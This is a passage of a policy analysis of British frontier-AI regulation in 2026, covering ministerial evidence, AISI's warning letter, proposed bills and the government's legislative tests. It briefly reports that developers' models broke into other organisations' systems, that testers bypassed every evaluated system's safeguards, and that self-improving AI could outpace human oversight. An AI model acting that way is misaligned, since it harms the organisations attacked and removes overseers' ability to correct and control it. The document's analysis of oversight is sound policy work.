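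In this example, each power depended on another. The regulator could not have paused the tests without the near-miss report, and the first assessment would have been worthless without the rule on material changes. The plan also depended on people. If AISI's staff had not been studying the model, or had felt obliged to keep their finding confidential, the regulator might have learned of the change only after an attack.

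### Models built abroad and weights already released

A British regulator would have less power over most of the leading developers than over Larkspur. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction build most of the best models, so the regulator could not pause their training.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the regulator could supervise at least some of its work directly. But that supervision might give the company a reason to move risky projects abroad. A British power to pause training would therefore work much better if other governments had similar powers.

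The committee's main answer was international cooperation. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for it by 18 February 2027. It wanted them to seek cooperation on access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases, and to consider a treaty. It also insisted that these talks should not delay a British law. This is sensible, because a domestic regulator can protect British customers immediately, even if it can do little about training abroad.

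Models whose weights are already public are harder to control. The committee warned that Chinese developers are releasing more of them and that low prices will probably speed up their adoption. The regulator could tell British companies not to build products on a dangerous model, which would protect the customers of firms that comply but would not stop criminals from using it. The proposed criminal offences might deter some people in Britain.

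For many cyberattacks, the best remaining defence is to repair the systems that criminals might attack. The committee noted that AI can help find weaknesses in these systems, but this protects essential services only if their operators can identify the affected systems and install repairs. Free models also weaken the case for some restrictions, because delaying a slightly better model may achieve little if a free one can already carry out the same attack. It is still worthwhile to delay a model that can do something no public model can.

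### Staff, changing thresholds and cooperation

Britain starts with an advantage in technical staff. The US government's equivalent of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But a separate regulator would need some of the same specialists. If it hired 25 of AISI's hundred or so technical staff, AISI would have less expertise just as the government began to rely on it more.

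The committee rightly said that the government would have to keep recruiting and renewing these skills, but the experts still have to be found. Independent evaluators could do much of the testing, and developers could pay for it, but the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of the evaluations.

Thresholds, especially those based on computing power, may go out of date even faster than staff's knowledge. The committee proposed making regulation more flexible and reassessing a system whenever its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. Parliament could put the developer's duties in the act and let ministers change the thresholds through regulations. This would make companies less certain about future rules, so ministers should publish the evidence for each change and give reasonable notice unless the danger is urgent.

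The most serious objection for AISI is that compulsion could end the cooperation it depends on. A company that now lets researchers study an unfinished model might start sending lawyers to every meeting and provide only what the law required. The committee called AISI's voluntary work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect it, which is one reason for having a separate regulator.

OpenAI and Anthropic weakened this objection by asking MPs for binding rules, since neither is likely to stop working with AISI if such rules are introduced. Google DeepMind and Meta gave no such assurance. Losing voluntary access would also matter less than it first appears, because developers are most likely to withhold a model when they have something to hide. A law could guarantee the minimum access evaluators need to judge whether a model is safe, and leave AISI free to negotiate for more.

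## August to December 2026: the British government's changing position

British ministers spoke about frontier AI much more urgently at the end of 2026 than at the beginning. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no reason to change AISI's status. On 30 November, twelve days after the Commons committee proposed its bill, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Developers' legal duties in Britain hardly changed between the two statements.

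### Narayan's evidence in February and July

Narayan defended the existing regime on 25 February, in a hearing transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that laws on privacy, equality and liability apply to AI as they do to any other statistical method. When a peer asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release, Narayan gave one example, the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decisions. In most other fields, he said, regulators check a company's compliance once its product is in use. He relied on AISI's tests to cover the period before release.

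Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that the previous committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a review covering all of AI. Ministers looked for gaps one harm at a time, and had found a gap in the Online Safety Act, which did not cover some chatbots. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same.

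He also welcomed what he saw as a shift in international discussions from abstract, long-term dangers to harms that people were already experiencing. But nine months later, his Prime Minister warned about AI that builds its own successors.

Narayan was more open to legislation on 8 July, when he gave evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal right to see a model before release. Narayan replied that the result mattered more than the method, and that he wanted to judge any new law by whether it would produce a better result. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States obtained unreleased models by law, while Britain obtained them by agreement from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited AISI's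 expertise for this access and did not rule out putting the arrangement into statute.

Maynard doubted that AISI's access was good enough. He said the institute had been unable to check how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing time was so short. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail, but he called Britain's access "very tenuous" and agreed that Britain could not stop the models' release. By calling the access tenuous, the minister conceded much of the case for a legal right to it, even if he doubted that Parliament could secure one.

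### Conditional promises from August to October

In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the current arrangements stopped protecting the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* called this one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate. Narayan's statement went further than his evidence in February, but was weaker than the government's position in January 2025, when ministers promised a law outright. He did not say who would decide that the arrangements had failed, or on what evidence.

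In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In September, Burnham told the Commons that this had improved the government's discussion of AI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Narayan had also moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, closer to the Prime Minister.

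Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in *The Times*, which he enclosed as an account of the government's approach. Ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", wording that did not commit them to any.

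In an October speech Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack similar to a recent healthcare breach in Australia. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro) reported that he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government planned to build on two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems. It would also consider stronger legal protections and how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

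Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at these protections. It had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that any reporting rule might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to AI companies.

Her criticism was accurate, because Narayan's appeal left each company to judge whether it could control its own model, as the voluntary regime already did. The speech had some political value, because MPs could now ask him why legislation was still not necessary. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) suggested that the wording was vague because the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

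### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's evidence

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He relied on a letter AISI had sent him the day before about the growing risks. He had asked AISI to publish the letter.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, said they believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

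Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how this could happen. Developers' agents already write code and run experiments, though people still set the research priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. Progress might slow down or speed up. If it speeds up, people may have too little time to measure one model's capabilities and test its safeguards before the next one arrives.

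According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. A government that waits for proof before legislating could therefore act too late.

Burnham told MPs that AI tools had helped whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) the week before, when the government had to take some services offline. Investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown, and part of the increase may have come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks.

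### Why ministers still preferred agreements

Ministers defended the voluntary regime partly by arguing that it was flexible. Narayan told the Joint Committee that static regulation might not suit the technology, and that ministers could regulate better when they knew the specific harm. The chatbot gap supports his argument, because ministers found it and sought a power to close it without writing a general AI law. But this method depends on somebody noticing the harm in time, and AISI's directors doubted that anyone would do so in the case of recursive self-improvement.

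Economic growth was another reason, since ministers wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment. However, the business minister, Blair McDougall, told MPs in July that firms' use of AI was often widespread but shallow, partly because people were unsure how far to trust it. Narayan had said in February that innovation and safety overlapped to a large extent. If they were right, some safety rules could help growth by making customers more confident in AI.

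The argument from early access was most convincing in July, when Britain had obtained by agreement access that no country outside the United States had obtained by law. It weakened in August, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, although that power may not cover models still in testing. It weakened again in September, when Anthropic released a model that AISI had not received. But the US government reportedly played a part in the decision not to share it, which suggested that a British statute might not have secured the model either.

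Narayan also argued that British law can do little about foreign developers. He told MPs in July that none of the leading companies was incorporated or trained its models in Britain, and that Chinese developers were releasing very capable models openly. He concluded that Britain also had to make its services harder to attack. The government later put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

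This argument is much weaker for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. In February, Narayan had counted its King's Cross teams among Britain's strengths. Britain can also set conditions for foreign companies that want British customers. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a rule could make a company explain what it knew about a dangerous model before selling it in Britain, though it would not stop the company from training the model abroad.

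### What was binding by December

None of the measures ministers discussed between August and early December had placed a legal duty on a company for developing a frontier model.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers had promised to pass it | None for developing a model |
| Extending that bill to government services | Ministers had promised a review | None |
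| Reporting AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration | Undecided |
| Emergency power to shut down AI systems | Rejected by ministers | None |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Private member's bill without government backing | A ban, if Parliament passed it |
| AISI's evaluations | By agreement | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 | Dependent on later national laws |

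The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was the closest to becoming law. It would strengthen cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These bodies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for breaking the rules. As the government described the bill, a developer might have duties because it ran a British data centre, or perhaps because it supplied an essential service, but not because it built a model.

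If a criminal used a model from Larkspur, the fictional developer in the earlier examples, to break into a hospital, the hospital would have 24 hours to report the attack. Larkspur would not have to report anything, even if its records showed how the criminal had got round the model's filter. The officials investigating the attack might not learn which model was involved, in which case they could not warn other hospitals about it.

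A rule that applies only to victims also fails when they haven't noticed the attack, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. If ministers add AI incidents to the bill, extending the duty to developers will make it much more effective.

The bill did not cover government services such as the DWP's either. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should cover these services. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. These steps may protect departments better, but they do not apply to the developers of the models.

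Peers had wanted a much stronger measure, a last-resort power to shut down AI systems, but the government rejected it. Mondaq argued that such a "kill switch" could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. The rejection is hard to reconcile with the principle Burnham announced in November, that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong. In Britain, that ability still belongs mainly to the company running the model.

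### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. The bill would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to such systems, and would call on Britain to lead an international coalition for a worldwide ban.

The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to Britain's security. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but it could cover much more than the name suggests. A model that is no better than people at most tasks but extremely good at hacking might qualify. A developer also may not know what a system can do until after building it. The power over precursors is therefore the most practical part of the bill, since officials could use it before anyone had broken the ban.

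The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq did not expect this one to get much further. Burnham's announcements on 30 November did not include a ban.

### The Cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, which would aim to take advantage of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. This should make the government more accountable, because MPs can question the Prime Minister about delays and he cannot easily blame another department. The new committee could also settle the disagreements that Breese described. But developers are not accountable to it, and Cabinet committees meet in private, so the public may never learn how ministers weighed safety against growth.

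He also called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and independent checks could create accountability in Bovens's sense if a law named the body that receives the reports, gave the experts a right of access, and set a penalty for refusing. Burnham has so far only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so companies can refuse both.

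A regulator could enforce a standard of human control, but someone would have to define it first. A developer might claim to be in control because it could switch off its model within an hour, but an agent could break into several networks in that time. The aim of using AI for good is too broad for a regulator to apply without much more specific rules on misuse.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would bind developers only if governments wrote it into their own laws. It would make governments accountable to one another, mostly through the risk of embarrassment. The compact's main attraction is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But WSOC-TV reported that Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails, and because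 the G20 works by consensus, he could block or weaken an agreement.

AISI's proposed international standards may be useful sooner than a compact. The institute was due to publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Even without a compact, evaluators in any country could use a good technical standard to check a developer's claims.

Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit. AISI had found that the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If it stayed at five months, the task length would grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit:

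2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

A model that can complete a task five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous, and the trend may not last. But a British law could take even longer. Mondaq did not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027. If Parliament then took a year to pass a bill and the trend continued, the task length would grow about 28-fold between the Prime Minister's evidence and the new law. Ministers could shorten the delay by introducing a bill without waiting for a King's Speech.

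### The 2024 tests in December 2026

The tests that the Conservative government published in February 2024 are still the most detailed official account of when Britain might legislate for frontier developers, though they do not bind Burnham's ministers. Narayan's August statement was close to the first test.

That test is whether existing mitigations are no longer adequate. AISI's directors had found significant limitations in current safety techniques, and developers had failed to contain their own models in the incidents between April and July. Onwurah had also told Narayan in February that AISI's testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system in the institute's December 2025 report.

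However, the known damage from the developers' incidents was limited, and the directors' most serious warning was uncertain and concerned future systems. The DWP attack is weak evidence until investigators establish which tools the attackers used and whether any safeguards failed. The test was probably still met, because ministers rely on AISI for this evidence and developers can build much more capable models in the time it takes to pass a law.

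The government must also have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks. By December it could choose from several, including the EU's duties, the Californian law and the Commons committee's plan to fill ten gaps. Burnham's own guardrails include incident reports and independent checks. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI legislation include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators.

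Ministers had not said which developers a law would cover, who would enforce it or what would justify stopping a release. The government had identified aims but not measures, so it had not met the literal terms of the test. This is a poor reason for further delay, because ministers could meet the test themselves by publishing the consultation they had promised for spring 2025.

Another test is whether ministers are not confident enough that all relevant parties will carry out voluntary measures effectively. There was good evidence that some companies would. AISI was again testing the latest models by October, and OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its internal tests. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer.

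However, the test covers every relevant party. In August, Narayan claimed access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, which left out some Western models and all the Chinese ones. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, Google had been slow to disclose its model's break-ins, and AISI had gone without a new model because the institute was outside the United States. Ministers could reasonably trust particular companies and still conclude that this test was met.

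Existing legal powers must also be unable to reduce the risks effectively. Data protection, equality and online safety law can already deal with many harms from AI in use. Ministers also had powers they had not yet used, including one to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In February Narayan added that developers would face separate criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material.

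None of this gave officials a general power to inspect a frontier model before release or block its release, as AISI's director confirmed in October. The training and release of frontier models therefore met the test, but many everyday uses of AI did not. The government would have had a more complete answer if it had carried out the review of gaps that MPs first requested in 2023.

The often forgotten fifth condition is that ministers must be confident that binding rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. A duty to report incidents would place little burden on a large developer, and OpenAI had told MPs it would accept one. A power to delay releases is harder to justify than a reporting duty, because British firms might wait months for a model that foreign competitors already had and criminals were already using from abroad. Ministers unsure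 about that power could still have introduced the reporting duty first.
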